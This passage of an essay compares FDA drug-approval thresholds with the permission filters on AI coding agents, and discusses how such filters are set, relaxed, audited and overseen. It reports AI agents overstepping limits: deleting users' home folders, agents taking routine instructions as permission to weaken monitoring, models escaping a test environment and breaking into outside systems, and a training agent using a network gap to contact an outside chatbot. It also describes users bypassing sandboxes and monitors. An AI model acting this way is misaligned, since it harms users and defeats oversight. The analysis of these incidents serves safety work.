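Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for the effect of the deadlines themselves. A review that runs past its deadline can no longer count towards the FDA's target, so reviewers with a 12-month deadline have much more reason to hurry in the eleventh month than in the thirteenth. If deadlines push reviewers into approving drugs too early, the mistakes should be concentrated among drugs approved just before a deadline.

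Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, using approval times going back to 1950. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that after 1992, a drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after, a pattern that didn't exist in earlier decades. The drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety problems later.

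The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind that a drug's label can carry, but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. He published his data and a corrected analysis, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises:

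| | Approved just before a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original article: withdrawn or given a black box warning | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected analysis | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected figures imply about 13 problem drugs in the group approved just before a deadline and 11 in the comparison group. The risk was about three times as high in the pre-deadline group, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.5 times. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, and reclassifying a few drugs could change it noticeably. The corrected data put only 28% of drugs in the pre-deadline group, while Throckmorton put most drugs at or near the deadline, so the two sides must have classified approvals differently.

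Drugs approved just before the deadline don't seem to have had more safety problems because drugs with hidden dangers take longer to review. Carpenter and his colleagues checked several signs of a difficult case, such as whether the drug was the first of its kind or the FDA had consulted outside advisers, and found no difference. If difficulty were the explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many safety problems as those approved just before it, but the 2007 paper found that they had fewer.

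The evidence therefore favours Carpenter, but the damage was limited. If the 88 drugs had shared the others' rate of problems, there would have been about nine fewer withdrawals or serious warnings over 13 years. A regulator could probably avoid many of those and keep most of the speed by hiring the extra reviewers without imposing a hard deadline. Carpenter recommended relying more on staff. A target for the average review time would also remove the sudden change in incentives at the deadline.

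### Tighter rules after Vioxx

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved it on 20 May 1999, three days before its six-month deadline. This fits Carpenter's pattern, but one case isn't enough to show that the deadline was to blame. Congress held hearings within weeks of the withdrawal, and in 2007 it gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. It also told the agency to build a system for detecting harms in patients' medical records. These measures mostly made missed harms easier to find and correct, without changing the threshold for approval.

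Diabetes drugs were an exception. In 2007, researchers linked one of them, Avandia, to heart attacks. The FDA responded in 2008 by telling companies to rule out an increase of more than 80% in the risk of heart attacks and strokes before a new diabetes drug was approved, and an increase of more than 30% with further data. Companies ran large trials to comply. None of the trials found that a new drug increased the combined risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths, and some found that the drugs prevented deaths. In 2020 the FDA proposed dropping the requirement.

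This is the clearest case of regulators relaxing a rule in response to evidence, and they had that evidence because the rule had been strict. If the FDA had simply refused to approve new diabetes drugs, nobody would have learned whether its fears were justified.

Accelerated approval was supposed to produce evidence in the same way, but its record outside HIV is mixed. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46. The FDA had given full approval to 29, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. At least nine of the 29 therefore had full approval without having shown that benefit. Some of the unproven drugs may still work, since a trial can fail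 to detect a real effect.

The second check was also slow. A confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed in 2019, but the manufacturer fought the FDA's attempt to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that could end its sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by simplifying withdrawal.

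### One trial by default

The 1962 requirement for at least two trials also weakened. A 1997 law let the FDA approve a drug on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory results or data on a related disease. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 onwards, new drugs were more often approved on one study than on any other number.

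In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA's default requirement for approval would be one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They wrote that the FDA could still ask for a second trial, for instance if nobody understood how a drug worked or if the first trial had a weakness.

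They acknowledged that a second trial strongly protects against useless drugs, since it cuts the chance that one falsely appears to work from the usual 2.5% to about 0.06%. But they argued that companies no longer test drugs at random, because modern biology gives good reasons to expect a drug to work before the final trial begins. They also argued that reviewers can examine a trial more carefully when they have only one to assess. Each trial also costs between $30 million and $150 million and can take years.

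The argument therefore depends on the share of candidate drugs that work. Suppose each trial also misses 10% of effective drugs. Requiring two successful trials then rejects 19% of effective drugs instead of 10%. If half of all candidates work, dropping the second trial reduces total harm as long as approving a useless drug is less than about 3.7 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. If only one in five works, it must be less than about 0.9 times as bad. This calculation leaves out the time and money saved, which favour one trial, and assumes that the confirmatory evidence doesn't screen out any useless drugs.

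Prasad and Makary didn't publish an estimate of that share or say how bad they thought each error was. They predicted a "surge" in drug development, which could lower the share if companies start testing weaker candidates. The FDA's January draft guidance on Bayesian trials offers a better way to lower the standard of proof, because companies would have to justify such assumptions in advance and outsiders could check whether they were right.

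Several former officials objected more to how the FDA made the decision than to the decision itself. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data drove the change and whether anyone else at the agency took part. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the reasoning acceptable and said that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial, but he wanted far more detail than a short article could give. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, said the policy and the way the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

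### Political pressure in both directions

Politics strongly influenced the FDA in 2026, but didn't always make it more permissive. Medical Economics reports that almost all of the agency's senior career officials left in the first year of the second Trump administration. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the FDA approved some flavoured e-cigarettes in May only after President Trump pressed Makary, who had been refusing. But Diana DeGette, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that the FDA had contradicted its own earlier guidance by demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Companies can plan for a strict or lenient standard more easily than for one that changes during a trial.

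In June of that year, the FDA (2026) also made a change that did not involve accepting weaker evidence. It clarified how much manufacturing data a company needs before first testing a drug in people, because some companies had been submitting more than the rules required. The agency expects this to save companies 6 to 12 months. Like hiring more reviewers, the clarification can reduce the drug lag without letting more bad drugs through.

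Makary resigned in May. In July his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, told DeGette that some of the policies Makary had announced in journals were not official. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* mentions policies on a type of cell therapy and on treatments for very rare diseases, but not the one-trial default. Diamantas promised to return to the FDA's usual way of issuing guidance, but he made that promise in a letter the agency hadn't released, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026).

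Diamantas's own resignation took effect on 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over, making her the third person to lead the agency in 2026. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, still advises companies to plan around the one-trial standard. Companies that do so are relying on a journal article by a former commissioner, and the agency has already disowned some of his other articles.

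## What pushes AI action filters towards permissiveness

In drug approval, the victims of a bad drug were easier to see than the patients who died waiting for a good one, at least until people with AIDS protested. Users of coding agents, by contrast, see every false block as it happens, while missed harms are rare, often come to light late, and may fall on somebody else. This pushes users and developers towards allowing more actions, although both tend to become stricter when the damage is easy to see.

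### Which error each person sees

Suppose a developer's agent sends 200 actions a day to a filter with the error rates Anthropic published in March, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The developer would run into about four false blocks each working week, while the filter would miss a harmful action about once every 290 working days. That is roughly 235 false blocks for each missed harm, and the developer may never connect the missed harm with the filter.

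| | Who notices in drug approval | Who notices with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| False block | Few people, since most patients never learn what they missed | The user, immediately |
| Missed harm | Patients, doctors, reporters and Congress | The user, if it hits their own files; otherwise a colleague or customer, perhaps weeks later |

The company that runs the filter also sees the friction it causes more easily than the harms it misses. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI tracks once its reviewing model, Auto-review, is in use: how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it keeps flagging. Nearly all of these measure friction, and OpenAI collects them automatically. To find missed harms, it has to have people and AI systems deliberately attack the reviewer.

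### How users loosen filters themselves

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have been proposing fewer actions they disliked.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence for Anthropic's view that many people click through by reflex. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake could approve 99.9% of all prompts. Most of the 3% that users refuse are probably harmless commands they didn't want. The tester study is better evidence of inattention, because every command it counted was clearly dangerous.

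The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They usually do so because the plan would build the wrong thing and they would have to live with the result, not because it is dangerous. So they can read carefully when they see a reason to, but a prompt about one shell command in the middle of a task rarely gives them one.

Many users go further and stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The interpreter rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can delete or upload anything the user can. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who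 writes a rule allows nearly everything. If they are shares of users who have written a rule, about a quarter of all users allow nearly everything.

Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The 62% figure may overstate how much users skip checks, since it counts someone who clicked once in a year the same as someone who never sees a prompt. But these exemptions probably accumulate, because each interruption gives users a reason to add one and they rarely have a reason to remove it later.

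OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff, who presumably know the risks better than most. Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" who let Codex run every command beginning with the word "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent without approvals or a sandbox. Others gave up on the rules and switched to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. The model is still trained to follow the rules in that mode, but no separate program enforces them.

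### How developers changed the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It also stopped charging those users for the extra text the classifier processes. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Large companies got more time, and their administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

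Whether this was a relaxation depends on what the user did before:

| Before the change | Effect of auto mode |
|---|---|
| Read every prompt carefully | Looser, because a classifier now approves most actions |
| Approved nearly everything | Probably stricter, judging by the tester study |
| Had a rule allowing all Python or all shell commands | Stricter, because auto mode suspends such rules |
| Had fixed another mode as the default | None, unless they choose to switch |

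The last row includes people who start every session with the checks bypassed. They have the most to gain from a filter, but a new default doesn't change what they do.

Anthropic's case for auto mode rests partly on safety and partly on output. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Among business customers, people who use auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that gap must exist because heavy users, who gain the most from fewer prompts, are more likely to adopt the mode. Still, managers can count code changes, while no similar count exists for prevented harms such as database deletions.

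Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say they eventually want fewer checks on agents. They complain that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to ask whether it may contact google.com. They hope agents will one day have the same permissions as employees, and suggest in a footnote that this could happen as soon as late 2026. They don't think agents can be trusted with that yet, and they call Auto-review a compromise. But a developer who expects to remove a restriction soon has less reason to defend it against current complaints.

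### Four days in July

OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program on 9 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). It included a new prompt for the reviewing model, also called Guardian. By 13 July OpenAI had withdrawn the prompt. Version 0.144.2 restored the old reviewing policy, and the release note gave the reason as "a prompting regression".

According to Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a blog about Codex, the problem was false blocks: the new prompt made the reviewer treat an ordinary upload to a private code repository as a data leak, and a routine script for changing passwords as an attempt to steal them. This is plausible, but Vaughan is the only source for it. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (highlearningrate, 2026), a newsletter that cites the same release, also reports a regression and the rollback but doesn't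 mention false blocks.

If Vaughan is right, we would expect this speed. Suppose a bad prompt doubles the false-block rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. The developer with 200 actions a day gets four more false blocks that week and complains. If the prompt instead doubles the miss rate from 17% to 34%, the same developer gets one extra missed harm in about 290 working days, and no team would trace that to a prompt change made months earlier.

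Some bugs make an agent's restrictions too lenient. OpenAI's notes for Codex version 0.170.0, released on 18 November and reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list a fix for a bug that removed existing sandbox restrictions from "child threads", the sessions an agent starts from its own. Such a bug doesn't interrupt users, so they are unlikely to notice it and have no reason to be annoyed by it.

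### Cyber-risk checks and verified professionals

Complaints about a different filter show the same imbalance. OpenAI also runs a classifier that checks conversations for signs that the user is planning a cyberattack. It isn't an action filter, which checks proposed actions for misbehavior by the agent. Vaughan writes that when the classifier detects a high risk, it hides the response or passes the request to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking.

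Vaughan counts at least ten substantial complaints on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. Many came from security professionals, whose vocabulary overlaps with that of attackers. For example, a "token" can be a stolen login or part of an ordinary sign-in page. The complaints can't give a false-block rate, because nobody knows how many conversations the classifier checked. The tracker also can't show how many attacks the classifier missed, because attackers wouldn't report them.

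OpenAI's remedy is a separate tier called Trusted Access for Cyber. People who verify their identity and show that they work in security get a less sensitive classifier and a model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, trained to help with defensive work. This fits the threshold formula well. If verified professionals are a tenth as likely as other users to be attackers, the evidence needed to block them should be about ten times as strong, even if both kinds of error are just as harmful as before. The separate tier also keeps the threshold the same for everyone else. A stolen account in this tier could do more damage than an ordinary one, which is presumably why OpenAI requires extra account security.

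The tier has problems in practice. Vaughan describes waits of several weeks and a rule that each member of a team must apply separately. One user reported that false alarms had blocked the verification process itself. The tier also doesn't change how Auto-review judges a Codex agent's actions, so that filter can still block a verified professional's work.

In late October OpenAI tried a different approach with version 0.166.0 of Codex, which gives clearer explanations when a safety check blocks a request and offers safer follow-up requests to choose from. This makes a false block less disruptive without letting any additional harm through.

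### When the harm is visible

If visibility drives the threshold, people should be stricter where a missed harm would be obvious and they would be responsible for it. The engineers Vorwerck interviewed do this. Kai Zhou, who works at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to approving each step when Claude comments in his name on a colleague's code. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, who said "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

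Anthropic chose these customers to advertise auto mode, so they aren't a fair sample. But Anthropic has no reason to exaggerate how often people turn its product off, so this part of the customers' accounts is more believable. The accounts also show that some people inside a company push for caution. Before auto mode existed, Nuro's engineers hated approving prompts, but the company thought skipping the checks was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Zhou built a compromise in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person.

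Some missed harms affect the user immediately. In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted people's files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had tried to define a temporary folder using the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This happened most often in Full Access mode with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger claims a loss of more than $10,000 from a later Codex session. Because these harms fell on the users themselves and came to light quickly, missed harms are better described as rare than as delayed or borne by other people.

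Visible damage doesn't always lead to a stricter filter, though. Seven weeks after Sottiaux's explanation, OpenAI removed Auto-review's checks from Full Access workflows, the mode where most of the deletions had happened (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.153.0 Stable*). The change may have removed few useful checks, since Full Access has no sandbox boundary to guard.

The clearest example of a developer tightening its filter followed a failure in its own systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised a review check in October, after its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. OpenAI employed the users, suffered the failure and controlled the filter, so nobody outside had to persuade it to make the change, whereas an outside customer who loses a server can only file a bug report.

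OpenAI also made two smaller changes to Codex in November. It documented rules that make Codex get fresh approval from a person for particular commands. It fixed unattended runs so that they ignore a project's configuration files unless the user has marked the folder as trusted, even if the user has let the agent write there. Releasebot lists no incident behind either change, so both may be ordinary maintenance. Still, they show that a developer can keep tightening controls on particular risks while relaxing the filter as a whole.

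These cases suggest that people relax a filter when its false blocks inconvenience them and its misses harm someone else, or when the misses are too rare to notice. The same people tighten it once they can picture what they would lose from a miss.

### When a looser filter prevents more harm

Both companies argue that strict checks can make agents more dangerous. Under the heading "Approval friction harms security", Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to Full Access, write sweeping rules, or approve things they don't understand. This can lead to harms like the deleted home folders. By contrast, in Vorwerck's interviews, Kunsman wanted the speed of bypassing the checks and chose auto mode as the safer way to get it.

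Harmful actions taken while the filter is switched off raise the overall miss rate, just as edits that skip the classifier do. In March, Anthropic's strict first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, against 17% for the full pipeline. If users never switched off the full pipeline but switched off the strict stage for more than about 11% of harmful actions, the strict stage would let more harm through. Users could easily switch it off that often, because it blocks one safe action in twelve.

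But some people will switch off any filter. Suppose users bypass the strict version for 25% of harmful actions, and its overall miss rate is 30%. The looser version misses less only if users bypass it for less than about 16% of harmful actions. If 15% of harmful actions come from people who would bypass any filter, the looser version's miss rate can't fall below 29.5%, barely better than the strict version's 30%. The safety gain therefore depends on how many people turn the filter back on. Anthropic's figure of 25% of sessions doesn't measure this, because it dates from before the default changed.

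The argument that a filter must be relaxed because users are switching it off can justify almost any change. If some users still switch it off after the first change, the team can relax it again for the same reason, until the filter blocks nothing and users have no reason to switch it off. The team can make this argument each time without measuring how many users returned to the filter after the last change. The people making it also often gain from a looser filter. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both sell agents that are worth more when they run for longer.

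The argument also assumes that users can turn the filter off. Garner Health used centrally managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If an employer also removes the option to bypass the checks, the share of actions that bypass them falls towards zero, and the stricter filter misses less harm. Every false block is still a drawback for the employer, since engineers may run the blocked command themselves or resent the tool, but the employer can no longer count it as a danger.

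Anthropic and OpenAI did better than the general argument suggests, because they replaced a tired person with a model rather than just making an existing filter block less. At least in Anthropic's tester study, the model caught far more of the same dangerous commands. A team that only raises its classifier's threshold, citing the same frustrated users, has made no such improvement. It has accepted more missed harms in every session where the filter was on, without counting how many users return as a result.

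## Judging a proposal to relax or tighten a filter

The best threshold for a filter depends on the base rate, the filter's discrimination and how bad each kind of error is. Before moving the threshold, a team should be able to say which of these has changed since it last set one. A rise in complaints may be a sign of such a change, or it may only mean that more people are using the agent. If traffic doubles and the filter stays the same, complaints will roughly double.

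A reviewer can take a proposal through these steps:

1. Ask which input has changed and how the team knows. If only complaints have risen, ask for the number per million actions.
2. Recalculate the total cost at the old and new settings, using both error rates.
3. Look for a narrow exception, or for better evidence about the disputed actions, before changing the threshold for everything.
4. Run the new setting silently beside the old one, so that it records its verdicts but blocks nothing.
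5. Release the change to a small share of users, then to more.
6. Before the release, write down which results would reverse it.
7. Record who decided, what cost ratio and base rate they assumed, and why.

### An invented case

Suppose a filter checks a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Users complain about needless blocks, and the product team proposes raising the threshold for blocking an action. All the figures here are invented.

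| | Present setting | Proposed setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 7% | 12% |
| False blocks a day | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Missed harms a day | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The change prevents about 6,000 false blocks a day but lets through one more harm every two days on average. It is therefore worthwhile only if one missed harm is less bad than 12,000 false blocks. If each false block wastes one minute, that is 200 hours of lost time.

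Assuming normally distributed scores, d′ is about 3.8 at both settings, so the proposal wouldn't improve the filter's ability to distinguish harmful actions from safe ones. The present setting would be the best available if a missed harm were as bad as losing about 330 hours, and the proposed one would be best if it were as bad as losing about 100. People who disagree about the proposal are disagreeing about how bad a missed harm is, and the company's incident records should give them some evidence.

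The 200-hour limit depends heavily on two guesses. If a false block wastes six minutes, the limit rises to 1,200 hours and the proposal looks much better. If 30 actions a day are harmful instead of 10, the limit falls to about 67 hours. The team should show the result for a range of values for both guesses.

A narrow exception might give most of the benefit of relaxing the whole filter, with much less added harm. Suppose 5,000 of the daily false blocks are uploads to the company's own code repositories, and one such upload every 20 days is harmful. Allowing all these uploads would be worthwhile unless one missed harm is worse than losing about 1,800 hours. The team would get five-sixths of the savings with about a tenth of the extra harm, and the threshold for deleting a database wouldn't change.

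### What a silent run can show

If the team only raises the threshold, the new setting will allow everything the old one allows, plus about 6,000 actions a day that the old one blocked. Reviewers can check a sample of those 6,000 and ignore the other 994,000.

This works only if the threshold is a number in the program. Many teams instead tell the reviewing model how bad each error is, which can also change its estimate of the risk. Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* describes an August 2026 study by Kudum and colleagues, who asked four AI models to estimate the chance that a proposed code change would fail. They gave the models identical evidence but told them either that both errors were equally bad or that accepting a bad change was ten times worse. The average estimate moved by between 7 and 10 percentage points for three of the models and hardly at all for the fourth. If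 a missed harm is ten times as bad as a blocked good action, a filter should block anything with more than a 9.1% chance of harm, so the largest shift, 9.6 points, was bigger than the threshold. Kudum and colleagues recommend asking the model only for the risk and weighing the errors in ordinary code. A proposal to "soften the wording" of a filter's instructions needs testing as if it were a new filter.

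A silent run also can't show what the agent would have done next if the new setting had allowed an action that the old one blocked, because the agent takes another route after the block.

### How much evidence a claim of safety needs

Teams often justify relaxing a filter by reporting that they audited many actions and found no harm. If the true harm rate is q, the chance of finding no harm in n randomly chosen actions is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). That chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3. So if an audit of n randomly chosen actions finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about **3/n**.

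To show that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team therefore needs 300,000 audits without a single harm. At two minutes each, the audits would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. In the invented case, even that result would be almost no evidence that the filter works, because only 1 action in 100,000 is harmful to begin with and a filter that allowed everything would have the same harm rate.

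Auditing the disagreements is far more efficient. The change is worthwhile if fewer than 1 in R of the newly allowed actions is harmful, where R is the cost ratio, so by the same rule the team needs about 3R audits that find no harm. If a missed harm loses the team 50 hours, R is 3,000 and the team needs 9,000 audits, or a day and a half of disagreements. These would take 300 hours, which the change would save in three days. If a missed harm loses the team 200 hours, it needs 36,000 audits. But if the estimate of half an extra harm a day is right, those 36,000 actions will contain about three harms and the audit will fail. It should fail in that case, because the change only breaks even at 200 hours.

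Finding one harm in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Reviewers who recognise only half of the harms they see would need twice as many audits, and they may miss the same harms the filter missed.

Complaints about false blocks arrive long before any of this evidence. If one false block in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the present setting produces about 70 complaints a week. It also misses about five harmful actions a week, and the team might hear about one or none. Even if somebody reported every missed harm immediately, the team would need about 60 days at each setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.7 missed harms a day from 1.2. At a product meeting in the second week, the team will have plenty of evidence about false blocks and nearly none about missed harms.

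### Releasing in stages and deciding when to reverse

A staged release limits the damage from a bad change, but it is a poor way to measure missed harms. If the team applies the new setting to 1% of traffic, it prevents 60 false blocks a day and adds one missed harm every 200 days. The team will know within a day whether users are happier. To measure misses, it should also send planted harmful commands through the live filter, with no real system to receive them. A thousand of these are enough to tell a 7% miss rate from 12%, at least for the kinds of harm the team thought to plant.

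Companies often try a filter on their own staff first. OpenAI gave Auto-review to its employees after good results on synthetic dangerous actions, and then offered it to customers. Staff report problems quickly, but they may do safer work than customers, so a low count of harms among them isn't strong evidence that a wider release would be safe.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes staged reviews of whole models, with separate stages for research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. A filter team could copy two of the checks. Before staff use a model outside its isolated environment,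 OpenAI replays recorded Codex sessions to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, it reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during staff use.

The reviews are meant to rest on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for a filter's threshold is much smaller, and in the invented example it could fit on two pages. It would contain the claim that a missed harm loses less than 200 hours on average, the incident records behind that claim, the audit of disagreements, and the assumptions that would undermine the claim if they were wrong.

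The team should agree on numerical conditions for reversing a change. The change in the invented example is expected to add about 15 missed harms in its first 30 days. If the team agrees to reverse it at 25, there is about a 1% chance of reversing it when the estimate is right, and an 84% chance when the true rate is double the estimate. These figures assume that the team finds nearly all the extra harms, so the audits must be running before the release. Checks promised for later can be delayed, as drug companies with conditional approval were often slow to finish the trials they had promised.

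A vague condition leads to arguments about whether the results have met it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a similar disagreement with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

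### Who should decide

The product team has the best data on false blocks and knows which ones stop people from working. It also benefits from almost every relaxation and hears from annoyed users daily, so it shouldn't decide how bad a missed harm is.

A safety team knows more about attacks and accidents, but it may be too cautious for fear of blame, as FDA officials were. Its position may also not be secure enough for it to resist pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

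Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Managers who want weaker safeguards than the group recommends therefore have to overrule it, but those managers are also responsible for revenue.

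An outside assessor has less to gain from either error. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company. They also need to see how the company works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An action filter is one of those controls, and an outsider with access only to the finished product can't see which actions bypass it.

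In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The terms limit what they can see and what they can publish:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The board committee gets the full report.
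- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms: OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Both organisations may say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

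Anthropic gave METR much broader access, but outsiders still can't check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter because releasing it could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

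That excuse is much weaker for a filter, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a model from a base rate, two error rates and a count of audits. Examples of missed harms could help attackers, so a company might reasonably keep those private. But an assessor should insist on the right to publish the totals.

Outside assessors are too slow to approve every change, though. OpenAI released and withdrew a new prompt for its reviewing model within four days in July, and Transluce's pilot takes six weeks. It's probably best for the product team to propose changes and measure false blocks, while the safety team measures misses and can veto the release. Someone senior to both should decide how much worse a miss is than a false block, after hearing from the people who would bear the losses. An outside assessor can check the records and rerun the tests a few times a year.

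### Tightening after an incident

A proposal to tighten a filter needs the same calculation. Suppose the company in the invented case adopted the looser setting and then lost 5,000 hours of work to one bad deletion. Each day, going back to the stricter setting would still add 6,000 false blocks and prevent half a missed harm, so it would be worthwhile only if the company lost more than 200 hours of work to the average missed harm.

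How far one incident should move that average depends on how many others the company has recorded. If it has recorded 200 missed harms with an average loss of 100 hours, the new loss raises the average to about 124 hours and the looser setting is still right. If it has recorded only 20, the average rises to about 333 hours and the stricter setting is better. Short incident logs tend to understate the average loss, so the first very large loss may make the estimate more accurate, though teams can also overreact to a vivid case.

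The team should also check whether the stricter setting would have stopped the deletion. The stricter setting misses 7% of harmful actions and the looser one 12%, so more than half of the harms that get past the looser setting would get past the stricter one too. Rerunning the command through both settings takes a few minutes. If both allow it, or if the command never reached the filter, switching to the stricter setting would add 6,000 false blocks a day without preventing a repeat.

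OpenAI tightened its controls in August for two separate reasons. The first was that in July its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. The evidence about Astra would have justified stricter controls even without the July incident, because each harmful action a filter misses can do more damage when the model is more capable.

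OpenAI's response to a smaller incident in September was closer to a narrow fix. An agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A more sensitive monitor would have saved at most those 15 minutes. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers before resuming. It now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

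A team can reasonably tighten a filter quickly and on its own, because users will report a mistake within hours. But an emergency rule should have an expiry date. Otherwise it may stay in force long after the team has fixed the original problem, because nobody wants to approve its removal.

### Signs that the threshold has drifted

A filter can become looser or stricter without anyone proposing it. Some signs are:

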